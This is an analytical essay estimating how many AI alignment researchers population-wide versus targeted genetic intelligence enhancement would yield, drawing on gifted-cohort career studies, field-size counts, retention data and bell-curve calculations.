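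A more general argument, which tsvibt takes from Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, underlies all this. Bostrom describes their "reversal test" in *Genetic Interventions*: anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase something should consider decreasing it, and if that would also be bad, they should explain why the present level is the best one. Applying the test to human ability, tsvibt says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI and that it isn't plausible that today's level is ideal, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

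The test is an effective reply to someone who is merely uneasy about change, but not to someone who rejects its starting point. A less able humanity might have taken another century to build powerful AI, or never built it, in which case making people less intelligent would have reduced this particular risk. tsvibt calls the argument a proof but immediately retracts the word. It is best seen as a way to shift the burden of argument.

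kman's reply to momom2, that a more capable society would mostly buy time which the plan already assumes, applies to most of these benefits. They would also arrive slowly. Even if 90% of births were enhanced from now on, enhanced people would not be a majority of adults for about half a century.

This objection is strong against counting on wiser voters to secure the initial pause. It is weaker as an argument that extra time would be worth little, because a pause that ended when the first enhanced children turned 25 would leave them no time to work. Yudkowsky and Soares want years or decades of research after that, and somebody would have to keep the pause in force throughout. The objection also assumes that the way out is a technical solution to alignment. tsvibt lists other ways out that nobody yet knows how to achieve, including persuading nearly everyone not to build AGI for a hundred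 years, which would consist entirely of buying time.

The need for wide access is a more serious problem, because it conflicts with the most attractive result in Shulman and Bostrom's table. Iterated embryo selection could transform elite science at 0.25% uptake, but the enhanced would then be a tiny minority with an enormous advantage, which is the situation tsvibt warns about. They might use their abilities well, but the majority couldn't force them to. A modest gain shared by nearly everyone, at 90% uptake, would avoid this danger, but it would produce few people, if any, at the levels that Benson-Tilsen and kman think alignment requires.

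## What very able people choose to do with their careers

An enhancement plan produces alignment researchers only if some of the enhanced people want the job. There are no enhanced adults to observe yet, but psychologists have followed naturally gifted children into middle age. The best-known project is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY). Julian Stanley founded it in 1971, and David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow have since led it at Vanderbilt University. It covers more than 5,000 people in five cohorts, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*.

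### Gifted children at fifty

Four of the cohorts consist of children who took the SAT, an American university admissions test, at about age 12. The SAT is hard enough to separate the top 1% of twelve-year-olds from the top 0.01%, whereas both groups get nearly everything right on an ordinary test for their age. The children in the most selective cohort scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or 630 in verbal reasoning before they turned 13. About one child in 10,000 does that well, which is as rare as an IQ of about 156, or 3.7 SDs above average.

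Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), in *Top 1 in 10,000*, caught up with 320 of these children ten years later. They were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate, and several had already produced notable scientific, technical or literary work. SMPY surveyed them again at about 50. The table compares them with two less selective cohorts and with a group of graduate students, whom SMPY recruited at about 25 from the top science and engineering departments in the United States. (STEM means science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

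| Outcome by about age 50 | Top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 200 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top STEM graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,159 | 491 | 334 | 525 |
| Doctorate, including medicine and law | 30% | 39% | 53% | 80% |
| STEM publication (life sciences counted separately) | 8% | 14% | 24% | 74% |
| Tenure at a research university | 3% | 5% | 11% | 14% |

The more able cohorts did more research, but the increase was gradual. People in the top 1 in 10,000 are a hundred times rarer than people in the top 1 in 100, but they were about three times as likely to have a STEM publication or a tenured post. Even in this cohort, three-quarters had published nothing in STEM and nine in ten did not have tenure at a research university.

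The graduate students had test scores close to those of the top 1 in 200, yet they were three times as likely to publish in STEM as the far more able top 1 in 10,000. Some gap is expected, since SMPY recruited the students after they had chosen science, but this one is large enough to matter for an alignment plan. A person's choice of field at 25 predicted whether they would contribute to it much better than a fifty-fold difference in the rarity of their ability did.

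*Systematic Literature Review*, a survey of research on gifted adults' working lives, describes a similar gap in a study by Pollet and Schnell. Only 35% of the participants from Mensa, a society for people with IQs of at least 130, held management positions, compared with 74% of those the researchers had chosen for high academic achievement.

Many of SMPY's other participants had demanding jobs outside research. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) combines the two less selective cohorts, 1,650 people in all. By midlife, 4.1% held tenured posts at leading research universities, 2.4% practised law at major firms or organizations, and 2.3% were senior executives of well-known companies. Business and law together accounted for slightly more of these positions than research universities did. In the top 1-in-10,000 cohort, more people held tenured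 posts (11%) than comparable positions in business or law (about 6%).

When SMPY researchers asked the most able cohort what made their lives worth living, 68% of the men and 75% of the women mentioned family, while only 18% of the men and 25% of the women mentioned work. A quarter of the women and fewer than a tenth of the men would not have worked 40 hours a week even in their ideal job. Planners who count every able entrant as a full-time researcher for life will overestimate how much research gets done.

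### Teenagers who already loved mathematics

SMPY selected its young cohorts by test scores alone. Contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad have usually also shown some interest in mathematics. Each country sends up to six teenagers a year, normally chosen through national competitions. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, used records of doctorates and publications to trace all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000.

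About 22% of these Olympiad participants had a doctorate in mathematics. One percent had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a considerable honour, and 0.2% had won a Fields Medal, the field's most famous prize. These rates are far higher than in the general population, but more than three-quarters of the group never earned a doctorate in mathematics, despite their talent and early commitment to it. Higher scorers were more likely to earn one, by about one percentage point for each extra point on the Olympiad's 42-point scale.

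Their home country also made a difference. Among contestants from high-income countries, 26% earned a mathematics doctorate. Contestants from low-income countries with the same score were about 15 percentage points less likely to do so and produced 34% fewer publications. Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the medallists' current jobs and found no sign that those from low-income countries had gone into other academic subjects or visible industry posts instead.

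The data did not show why. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and a graduate without family money may need a better-paid job. Some contestants may also have competed mainly to get into a good university. Akínfadérìn, who compiled data on Nigeria's contestants from 2006 to 2021, found that 60% worked in technology or engineering and two-thirds lived abroad.

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) checked whether the top 100 contestants in each of five olympiads in 2000 had earned a doctorate in any subject, and found that 58% of the 500 had. The share was 65% or 66% in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but only 46% in informatics, the programming olympiad. A likely reason is that software companies pay well and don't require a doctorate. Alignment research would compete with those companies for the same people. Three members of OpenAI's founding team (Greg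 Brockman, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba) had taken part in olympiads.

### Why equally able people enter different fields

The effect of home country suggests that able children's careers depend partly on what they see around them. For *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patents to the tax records of about 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. In New York City, where the researchers also had school test scores, differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between children from richer and poorer families.

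Bell and colleagues also found that children who grew up near many inventors in a particular technology were more likely to patent in that technology, even if they later moved away. Among adults living in Boston, for example, those from Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, which has many medical-device firms, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Girls were more likely to invent in a technology if they grew up near women who did, but growing up near male inventors had no such effect on them. Good schools or high general ability would not produce such specific patterns, so Bell and colleagues think role models and personal contacts are the more likely cause.

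The children of inventors were about nine times as likely as other children to become inventors, although genes and family money probably account for some of that. If growing up with an alignment researcher had an equally large effect, it would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance of going into alignment to almost one in a hundred. This supports starting with families who already worry about AI, but about 99 in 100 of their children would still do something else. Under population-wide enhancement, very few children would meet an alignment researcher.

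Able people also differ in what work they like. Psychologists measure vocational interests separately from ability, usually by asking people how much they would enjoy various activities, such as repairing a machine or teaching a class. Gifted people's interests vary about as much as everyone else's, so there is no reason to expect a more intelligent generation to all choose the same kind of work.

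Interests are partly heritable. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Vocational Interests* (Betsworth and colleagues, 1994) compared twins, biological families and adoptive families, and attributed about 36% of the differences between people's interests to genes and about 10% to a shared home. This makes GeneSmith's idea of selecting for a disposition to do alignment work a little more plausible. But the study covered broad interests, such as science, art or business, and concern about AI risk is far narrower. A twin study also can't supply the list of genetic variants a clinic would need.

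People's interests are fairly settled by the time they choose a career. *The Stability of Vocational Interests From Early Adolescence to Middle Adulthood* (Low et al., 2005) combined many long-running studies and found that interests are already moderately stable at 12, become much more stable during the university years, and then stay that way for at least two decades. Interests also predict occupations reasonably well. *How Accurate Are Interest Inventories?* (Hanna and Rounds, 2020) found that people's measured interests matched the occupation they chose about half the time. An advocate who wants to influence enhanced children's careers would therefore do best to reach them before their early twenties, and would have more success with those who already like technical or policy work.

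Even so, many people change fields. Webb, Lubinski and Benbow, in *Mathematically Facile Adolescents with Math-Science Aspirations*, tracked 1,110 people from SMPY who were in the top 1% at age 13 and planned to take a degree in mathematics or science. Their abilities, interests and school experiences predicted who completed one. But many who took other degrees later moved into mathematical or scientific jobs, and many science graduates moved into other fields.

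Career choice also depends on the balance between a person's abilities. In the top 1-in-10,000 cohort, 28% of the men and 8.5% of the women had a STEM publication by age 50, although the women were somewhat more likely to have a doctorate. The women's mathematical and verbal abilities were more evenly matched, and their interests were broader. Genetic enhancement of general intelligence would presumably raise both abilities together. It might therefore produce many people who could do well in almost any field and would have less reason to choose a technical one.

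### The alignment share today

To estimate the alignment share, we need the number of people in the field and the number able enough to join it. The most recent detailed count is from September 2025. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page that draws on that count, gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in governance and policy, or 1,100 in all.

Since the ability threshold is unknown, suppose for illustration that it is an IQ of 145, three SDs above average. About one person in 740 scores higher than that. High-income countries, where most of the field works, have about 1.1 billion adults, of whom about 1.5 million would be above 145. If all 1,100 people in the field were above it too, the alignment share would be:

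1,100 ÷ 1,500,000 ≈ 0.0007, or about 1 in 1,400

Each part of this calculation is open to dispute. The count covers organizations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses many researchers in universities and in Chinese institutes. *Safety Research & Resources* also cites an estimate from 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major risks from AI. With 3,000 people in the field, the share would be 1 in 500. But some people in the field are surely below 145. If only a quarter of the 1,100 were above it, the share would fall to about 1 in 5,500.

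Alignment hardly existed as a career before about 2010, so most people over 40 could not have chosen it when they started work. High-income countries have perhaps 350 million people between 20 and 40, of whom about 470,000 would have an IQ above 145. If the whole field came from this group, about 1 in 430 of them would work in alignment. That share is probably a better guide to how a new generation would behave.

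One in a thousand is a reasonable round figure for the alignment share, but the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower.

The share also depends on how many people the field can take. MATS, the best-known training fellowship for alignment researchers, had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in its summer 2026 programme. Many of the rejected applicants were probably willing to do the work but will end up in other careers, so the current alignment share understates how many people are interested. An exceptionally able person would be more likely than most to get a place, but a large enhanced generation would need far more mentors, jobs and funding than the field has now.

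### How long people stay

Research careers take years to produce results, so a plan also depends on retention, the share of entrants who are still in the field after a given time. MATS has some of the most detailed records. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruitment notice, reports that the program had 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. The earlier *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found nearly the same share, with 49% in alignment jobs or internships and another 29% doing alignment research independently.

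The newest survey, MATS (2026), is harder to interpret. It covers 123 alumni who responded in the third quarter of 2025. In each cohort, 83% to 100% of respondents worked at an AI safety organization, but 50% to 100% worked at a frontier AI company. Many respondents must therefore be in both categories. Each cohort had only 4 to 20 respondents, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

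Retention is lower among people who have committed less to the field. According to Longterm Wiki, 37% of the 2022 cohort of BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, work in the field full-time. MATS fellows, by contrast, have already passed a competitive application process, and most have already decided on a career in AI safety.

Even the 80% figure covers only a short period. If the typical MATS alumnus finished two years ago, about 10% leave each year. At that rate, about 35% would remain after ten years and 12% after twenty. Losses might slow down, though, because the people least suited to a field tend to leave it first.

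Many alignment researchers came from the effective altruism movement, which provides a slightly longer record. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* follows 38 people who were giving away a large part of their income. Five years later, 9 of the 16 who had given about half were still doing so, as were 8 of the 22 who had given about a tenth. Overall, 45% had kept up their giving, equivalent to losing about 15% of the remaining donors each year. Most of the people the author talked to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. The sample is very small, though, and it is easier to stop donating than to change careers.

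*More empirical data on value drift* found that highly engaged members of the community were less likely to drop out than earlier estimates had indicated. It used several additional samples and counted people as having dropped out only if they had both left the community and stopped doing work that the community considers high-impact.

Ordinary science doesn't retain people especially well either. *Changing Demographics of Scientific Careers* (Milojević et al., 2018) tracked researchers who published in astronomy, ecology and robotics. Half of those who began publishing in the 1960s were still publishing about 35 years later. Among those who began around 2010, half had stopped within about five years, mostly because universities now train far more researchers than they can employ permanently. Alignment could develop the same problem if an enhanced generation entered the field faster than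 it added jobs.

### Why enhanced people might choose differently

SMPY's most able cohort is only about halfway to Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven SDs. Within the range that SMPY observed, people whose ability was a hundred times rarer were roughly three times as likely to do research. If the share who work on alignment followed the same pattern, starting from one in a thousand at three SDs, it would reach about one in seven at seven SDs, which might well count as the "good chunk" that kman expects. But this extrapolates a trend that ends at one person in 10,000 to one in a trillion. The trend also comes from established sciences with secure jobs, and concern about AI risk may not increase with ability in the same way.

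SMPY's participants were also rare enough to choose whatever careers they wanted. If many more people were as able, universities, hospitals and law firms could not give all of them the kind of position that SMPY's participants held. Some might turn to alignment because the more established careers were full. Population-wide enhancement would have this effect more than targeted enhancement, since a dozen exceptional people could still work wherever they liked.

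The parents would not be typical either, since the first to pay for a new genetic technology would probably be rich and ambitious for their children. The study of inventors suggests that wealth would widen those children's choices, but many of the parents may hope their children go into medicine or finance.

The hardest thing to predict is how attractive alignment will be when the children grow up. A field's appeal can change a lot in 20 years. American universities awarded about 59,000 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2004, about 38,000 in 2009 after the dot-com crash, and more than 100,000 in 2022. Alignment has grown even faster, from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. If it grew by 25% a year for another two decades, it would employ about 95,000 people, and the alignment share would be many times what it is now.

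It could also shrink. If the shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares want came first and held, the enhanced children would grow up in a world where nobody had been allowed to build a more dangerous AI for 20 years. Some of them might see alignment as the great unsolved problem, but others might think of it as their parents' worry, much as people born after the Cold War tend to think about nuclear weapons.

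## How many alignment researchers each plan would yield

A plan's yield is the number of added people above the ability threshold who end up doing alignment work. It depends on several factors, including the generation's interest in alignment. Nobody appears to have published a calculation of it for either kind of plan. Noosphere89 guessed 300 to 500 recruits but did not show a calculation. If one able person in a thousand goes into alignment, 300 recruits would require 300,000 enhanced people above the threshold. For the guess to be right, either the programme would have to be very large or people would have to be far more interested in alignment than they are today.

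The closest published model was built for The Uncertain Future, a website that turned people's guesses about technology into a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?* (Shulman, 2009) explained iterated embryo selection to the site's visitors, and *A9 Math*, another page on the site, explains how enhanced researchers would change the forecast. The model starts with 100,000 ordinary researchers. For each year, it adds the selected researchers conceived at least 20 years earlier, counting each as the number of ordinary scientists they could replace. If parents conceived 1,000 such researchers a year for ten years, and each could replace ten scientists, these researchers would add the equivalent of 100,000 people and double the speed of research.

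In the site's model, nobody over 20 dies or retires before 2070, and all the extra research brings AI sooner. Visitors could not enter the share of people who would work on making AI safe, so the model can't estimate how many alignment researchers a plan would yield. But one can estimate that number the same way, by multiplying rough guesses.

### Two formulas

The formulas below are an original illustration and do not come from the literature.

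Population-wide yield = births × uptake × (share above the threshold after the gain − share above it before) × share reaching research careers × alignment share × retention

Targeted yield = children × share reaching the threshold × share reaching research careers × alignment share × retention

The first formula subtracts people who would have been above the threshold anyway. The second can omit this step because a group of a hundred ordinary children has only about a 0.3% chance of including someone with an IQ above 160.

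The last three factors appear in both formulas but can have different values in each. The share reaching research careers is the fraction of able people who get the training and the kind of job that alignment work (including policy research) requires. The alignment share applies only to those people. Estimates from present-day counts, such as one in a thousand, already combine the two shares, because they divide the number of people in the field by the number of able adults. Anyone using such an estimate should set the share reaching research careers to 1 to avoid counting the same losses twice.

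### A million births against a hundred children

Suppose that the parents of a million children use a method that adds 12 IQ points, or 0.8 standard deviations (SDs). In a country with 4 million births a year, that would be 25% of one year's births. Suppose also that the hardest alignment problems need someone with an IQ above 160, which is four SDs above average. Without enhancement, about 32 of the million children would reach that level. The method raises the children's average by 0.8 SDs, so the threshold is 3.2 SDs above their new average and 687 of them reach it, 655 more than without enhancement.

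If 1% of them enter alignment, the plan produces 6.6 alignment researchers. The rate could be 1% if a quarter went into research and one in 25 of those researchers chose alignment. A quarter is about the share of SMPY's most able cohort who had a STEM publication. If a tenth of the remaining alignment researchers left each year, about 2.3 of the 6.6 would still be in the field after ten years.

A targeted plan with a hundred children, all above 160, would match this if 6.6% of them entered alignment and stayed as long. In general:

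Matching share = ordinary alignment share × added people above the threshold ÷ targeted children above the threshold

The targeted children would have to be 6.6 times as likely to choose alignment as other people of similar ability.

Cutting the gain from 12 points to 5 reduces the number of people the method adds at 160 or above by six-sevenths. About 123 of the million children would reach 160, only 91 more than without the method. If 1% of those 91 became alignment researchers, the method would add 0.9 of a researcher, and the matching share would fall to 0.9%. A hundred targeted children with no special interest in alignment would then yield slightly more researchers than a million births.

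Gwern's simulation of embryo selection with the genetic scores of 2016 found that parents could expect a gain of less than 5 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos gave about 3 points before counting losses. But some embryos are abnormal, some don't survive freezing, and others fail to implant or miscarry, so a couple often can't have the child with the best score. With those losses included, the gain was 0.4 points in one group of IVF patients and 0.7 in another. A million births with a gain of 0.7 points would add about seven people above 160. If 1% of such people became alignment researchers, about one programme of this size in 14 would produce one.

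The example also favors the targeted plan by assuming that all hundred children pass the threshold. GeneSmith and kman's 500 edits would give children of average parents a mean IQ of about 150. If their scores varied as much as everyone else's, only 25 of the hundred would exceed 160, and 26% of those would have to enter alignment to match the million births. Children averaging seven SDs above the mean would nearly all pass, but the method for producing them is further from being ready.

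The cost of enhancing a hundred children also differs greatly from that of screening embryos for a million births. Gwern estimated that scoring ten embryos cost about $3,500 in 2016 prices, not counting IVF. For a million couples that is $3.5 billion, or more than $5 million for each added person above IQ 160. At Benson-Tilsen's very rough price of $100,000 a child for a stronger method, the same money would pay for 35,000 children with a far larger gain. That method isn't available yet, and parents would pay most of the cost of a population-wide plan. Still, by these estimates, a strong method would be a better use of limited money than a weak one once it exists.

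### Moving the threshold

The threshold of 160 was arbitrary, and it affects the result more than any other number in the example. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, again with a million enhanced births and 1% of able people entering alignment. The last column gives the share of a hundred targeted children, all above the threshold, who would have to enter alignment to match the 12-point plan.

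| Threshold | Above it without enhancement | Added by 5 points | Added by 12 points | Matching share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ 130 (+2 SD) | 22,750 | 25,000 | 92,300 | Impossible (923 entrants needed) |
| IQ 145 (+3 SD) | 1,350 | 2,480 | 12,550 | Impossible (126 needed) |
| IQ 160 (+4 SD) | 32 | 91 | 655 | 6.6% |
| IQ 175 (+5 SD) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 13 | 0.13% |
| IQ 190 (+6 SD) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.1 | 0.001% |
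| IQ 205 (+7 SD) | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 0.0003 | Practically 0 |

At an IQ threshold of 145, the million births yield more alignment researchers than the hundred targeted children, even if all hundred go into alignment. At a threshold of 205, the 12-point gain adds one person above the threshold for every 3.6 billion births, or about one every 27 years if every family in the world used the method. Similarly, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen strongly supports removing lead from the environment but doesn't expect it to raise humanity's maximum intelligence by much.

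If both groups are equally interested in alignment, the two plans tie at a threshold of about 168. For a 5-point gain, they tie just below 160. These figures assume that all hundred targeted children pass the threshold. If the children average 150 instead, the tie rises to about 182, where each plan would produce fewer than two people of the required ability. Below that point the million births do better, and above it neither plan would produce many. To come out ahead, a targeted plan therefore needs both a high threshold and a method strong enough to carry most of its children past it.

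The population-wide plan has a different weakness, which is that it does best at thresholds many living people already meet. By the same bell-curve arithmetic, high-income countries have about 35,000 adults with IQs above 160. Persuading seven of them to change careers would match the whole yield of a million births with a 12-point gain, without the wait of 20 to 25 years. At a threshold of 145, matching the yield would mean persuading 126 people out of 1.5 million. Where the required ability is that common, recruiting living people looks far easier than enhancing a generation. Where nobody alive has the required ability, neither recruitment nor a 12-point gain can work.

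A 50-point IQ gain across a million births would put about 120 people more than seven SDs above the mean. If 1% of them chose alignment, the field might gain one researcher at that level. The same gain in a hundred children would almost certainly produce nobody at that level. This is a good argument for Benson-Tilsen's combination of a large gain and many births.

### The example with today's alignment share

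Assuming that 1% of the added people would work on alignment is generous by present standards. At the rounder estimate of one in a thousand, the 655 people added by a million enhanced births would include 0.66 alignment researchers. Getting ten would take about 15 million enhanced births, even if none of the ten left the field. A hundred targeted children would yield as many alignment researchers as the million births if 0.66% of the children entered the field.

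Both yields have fallen tenfold, but the targeted children must still be 6.6 times as likely as other able people to choose alignment. The ordinary alignment share changes how many researchers each plan produces, but not which plan produces more. Retention and the share reaching research careers also cancel out if they are the same for both groups. If targeted children were twice as likely to reach research careers, those who did would need to be only 3.3 times as likely to choose alignment.

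Inventors' children are nine times as likely as other children to become inventors, which suggests that family background could produce a ratio as large as 6.6. Ability might also produce it. tsvibt expects sufficiently able people to work out for themselves that alignment is hard and that failure would be deadly. If interest in alignment tripled whenever ability became a hundred times rarer, as research activity roughly did in SMPY, the targeted children would need an IQ of about 184 to be 6.6 times as interested as people at 160. Both comparisons extrapolate from established careers to a very small field.

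The present share is uncertain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) arrives at its count of 1,100 people through an intuitive guess for each organization, informed by staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising from one edition to the next, and inferred that the true current number might be 50–100% higher. The author replied that the new edition covered more organizations and also used a cruder assumption about past staffing. If the commenter is right, the field has 1,650 to 2,200 people, and the share among adults above 145 in high-income countries is about one in 900 to one in 700, rather than one in 1,400.

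The number of able people is even less certain. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt's sequel of January 2026, estimated that about 11 million people in the world have an IQ above 145, and remarked that almost none of them were doing anything about AI risk. Another commenter objected that this assumes a world average of 100, when test makers set that average using people in rich, healthy countries. Assuming an average of 90 cut the estimate about elevenfold, to 1 million. A later country-by-country estimate gave 7.5 million, though some countries' test data may come from unusually able groups. Dividing the field's 1,100 people by these totals gives a share between one in 10,000 and one in 900.

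Multiplying several uncertain factors produces a lopsided range of possible answers. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends a log-normal distribution for such cases, meaning that the logarithm of the answer follows a bell curve. Suppose that the alignment share could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the number of added people by a factor of three, and retention by a factor of two. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty is closer to a factor of eight than to the factor of 30 that would result if all three were wrong in the same direction. The estimate of 0.66 of a researcher then becomes a range from 0.08 to about 5.

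However, the errors may not be independent. The Uncertain Future's creators acknowledged this weakness in their model, where one discovery could change several estimates at once. In the alignment example, if the public lost interest in AI risk, fewer people would enter the field and fewer would stay.

Even the top of that range is a tiny number of researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found that technical staff was growing by about 21% a year, or more than 120 people. A million enhanced births would therefore add fewer researchers than the field gains in a few weeks. Enhancement could be worthwhile only if the added people can do something that ordinary recruits can't.

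### Whether the bell curve can be trusted

All of these figures depend on the far upper end of the ability distribution, where there is very little evidence. Genetic theory gives some support to a smooth curve there. *Thinking positively* sets out the "continuity hypothesis", which holds that high ability comes from the same genes and environments that produce ordinary differences, in more favourable combinations. When many small influences add up, the total follows a bell curve. *Genetics and intelligence differences* gives a reason the low end might differ. A single new mutation or a childhood injury can greatly reduce intelligence, while exceptional intelligence requires nearly everything to go right. On that view, the upper tail should not have the bump that severe disorders cause at the bottom.

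But a bell curve of genetic scores doesn't guarantee a bell curve of ability. IQ scores can't show whether ability follows one, because test makers convert raw results to fit the curve. They do this with samples of a few thousand people. Only about one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160 or higher, so most such samples would include nobody in that range, and even a score of 160 is an extrapolation.

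Small errors in the assumed spread of ability change these estimates a lot. If ability varied 7.5% more widely than the standard curve implies, about 100 people in a million would be above the four-SD threshold without enhancement, three times as many as under the standard curve. A 12-point gain would then add about 1,360 people per million instead of 655.

Selection would move the spread in the other direction. The calculation so far adds 12 points to every child's IQ and leaves the differences between children unchanged, but choosing the best of ten embryos doesn't do that. A clinic can select a future adult with an IQ above 160 only if at least one of the ten embryos would become such a person, and the chance of that is at most ten times the chance for a single embryo. So whatever score the clinic uses, selection can raise the number of people above 160 from 32 in a million to at most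 317, which rules out the figure of 687.

The average rises, but the chosen embryos all have fairly good scores, so they differ less from one another than embryos picked at random. With this narrowing included, and Bostrom's spread of 7.5 points within a family unchanged, about 230 children in a million would exceed 160. The method adds about 200 people, less than a third of the original estimate of 655. If 1% of them entered alignment, that would be two researchers, and a hundred targeted children would yield as many if 2% entered. At a threshold of 145, the narrowing cuts the addition by about half, to roughly 6,200, so the million births would still produce more researchers unless 62% of the targeted children went into alignment.

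The same limit applies to weaker selection. Choosing between two embryos can at most double the number of people above any IQ threshold, whereas a uniform rise of 4 points would nearly triple the number above 160. Gene editing would come closer to a uniform rise because it changes the embryo itself.

### IQ and the ability to do alignment research

The relevant threshold is research ability, and IQ is only a proxy for it. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* lists creativity, taste, wisdom and judgement among the qualities the work needs. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt guesses that strategic competence and philosophical problem-solving require high intelligence together with other, unknown traits. A higher IQ can partly make up for a lack of those traits, but he expects that it would take a large increase in IQ to make up for a small lack.

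If research ability correlates at 0.5 with IQ, and enhancement raises it at the corresponding rate, a gain of 0.8 SD in IQ raises research ability by only 0.4 SD. A million births would then add about 127 people at least four SDs above average in research ability, down from 655. A hundred targeted children with IQs of 175, five SDs above average, would average only 2.5 SDs above the mean in research ability, and about four of them would pass the four-SD threshold. For the two plans to yield equally many alignment researchers, those four would have to be 30 times as likely as other able people to enter the field, up from 6.6 times.

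The weak correlation hurts the targeted plan more because its children had only a small margin. With IQs seven SDs above average, about 28 of the hundred would pass, and the required ratio would drop to 4.5. If IQ is a poor guide to research ability, a targeted plan should set its IQ target far above the level of research ability needed. Benson-Tilsen's target of seven SDs therefore makes more sense, even if six SDs of research ability would be enough.

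The missing traits might also be unrelated to IQ, in which case people would have them only by chance, a problem Benson-Tilsen raised in the *FAQ*. If alignment also required an independent trait found in one person in 44 (two SDs above average), the million births would yield 15 suitable people instead of 655, and the hundred children would yield about two. The ratio between the plans would stay the same, but the targeted plan would depend on whether a couple of people wanted the job.

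### Whether everyone above the threshold counts equally

Real research probably has no sharp threshold below which people are useless and above which they are all equally valuable. Suppose the value of a person's research triples with each extra SD of ability. Then a person seven SDs above the mean produces as much value as about 2,200 people of average ability, and a hundred such people produce as much as about 219,000. Raising a million people by 0.8 SD adds as much value as 2.6 million people of average ability would produce. If the two groups are equally likely to enter alignment, the population-wide plan therefore adds about 12 times as much research value.

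But if value rises tenfold with each SD, a hundred people at seven SDs are worth a billion average people, while the gain across a million births is worth only about 75 million. The targeted plan then yields about 13 times as much value. At five SDs, the hundred people would be worth just 10 million average people, less than the gain across the million births. Without a threshold, the comparison therefore depends on how steeply the value of research rises with ability, which nobody has measured for alignment.

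The value of another researcher also depends on how many there are already. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed out that a field with 500 people should have much more than half the chance of success it would have with 1,000. If the required ability is common, the 126 entrants from the 145 row of the table would join a field that already has plenty of such people, and each would add less than the average member does. If nobody has ever had the required ability, the first person to have it might matter more than everyone who followed. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives rough figures for the size of great projects, which range from about 400,000 people on the Apollo programme to about 3,000 researchers on the Human Genome Project and one person, Newton, on the law of gravitation.

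## What changes when a plan needs particular people to agree

Depending on a hundred children rather than a million does not by itself make a plan more fragile. Suppose each of the hundred has a 6.6% chance of choosing alignment, which gives an expected 6.6 researchers. The million births, which put 655 extra people above the threshold, give about the same expected number if each of those people has a 1% chance. If everyone chooses independently, the chance that nobody takes up the work is about 0.1% in both cases (0.934^100 for the hundred and 0.99^655 for the 655).

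A targeted plan may produce no researchers at all if the expected number of recruits is very small. If twenty children each had a 5% chance of volunteering, the plan would yield one researcher on average, with a 36% chance of none. Reducing the chance of none to below 5% would require either about 60 children or twenty who were nearly three times as likely to volunteer.

### Causes that sway a whole cohort

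These figures treat each child's decision as independent. But a few dozen enhanced children might have a lot in common, including their schools, their parents' friends and what they were told about why they exist. The first users may well come from one social circle. The Berkeley Genomics Project held a meeting for investors, companies, scientists and interested parents at Lighthaven, which Undark (2026) describes as a home base for the rationalists, the community around LessWrong.

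Suppose there is a 50% chance that something turns all hundred children in a cohort against alignment work, and that otherwise each child has a 13.2% chance of taking it up. The expected number of researchers is still 6.6, but the chance of getting none is now just above 50%. Enlarging the cohort would barely reduce that chance, because whatever put off a hundred children would also put off a thousand.

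*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests how this might happen. The first enhanced people could form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and check each other's reasoning less. If enhancement is controversial, other people might persecute them, and they might become selfish or nihilistic in response. Keeping the children apart from each other might be no better. tsvibt suspects, though he calls this speculative, that some very able children who lack peers drift towards projects they can pursue alone, and that being able to befriend many others like them would make them keener to work with the rest of humanity.

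Some shared causes would not reach a large population. A falling-out with one funder, or an admired older child who thinks alignment is a waste of time, could turn a cohort of twenty away from the field without affecting a million children elsewhere. Other causes would reach everybody. Alignment could lose its funding or reputation, or a long and successful pause could make the danger seem remote. The enhancement method itself might be a shared cause. If most clinics used the same genetic score, and the variants that raise IQ also made people slightly less interested in distant risks, the whole generation would be slightly less inclined to work on alignment.

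Spreading a plan over many communities therefore removes only part of the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people everywhere lose interest in alignment, and that if they don't, each community still has a 37.5% chance of turning against it. A plan confined to one community then fails half the time. A plan spread over twenty independent communities almost never fails for local reasons, but it still fails 20% of the time, and expanding it to two hundred would not lower that figure.

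### When a bigger risk of failure matters

If every researcher adds the same amount of progress, a shared cause doesn't lower the expected benefit. A plan that yields 13 researchers half the time and none otherwise is worth about as much, on average, as one that reliably yields six or seven.

If alignment needs only one researcher to succeed, the shared cause can matter a great deal. The table shows the chance that at least one does, again with a hundred children and an average of 6.6 recruits.

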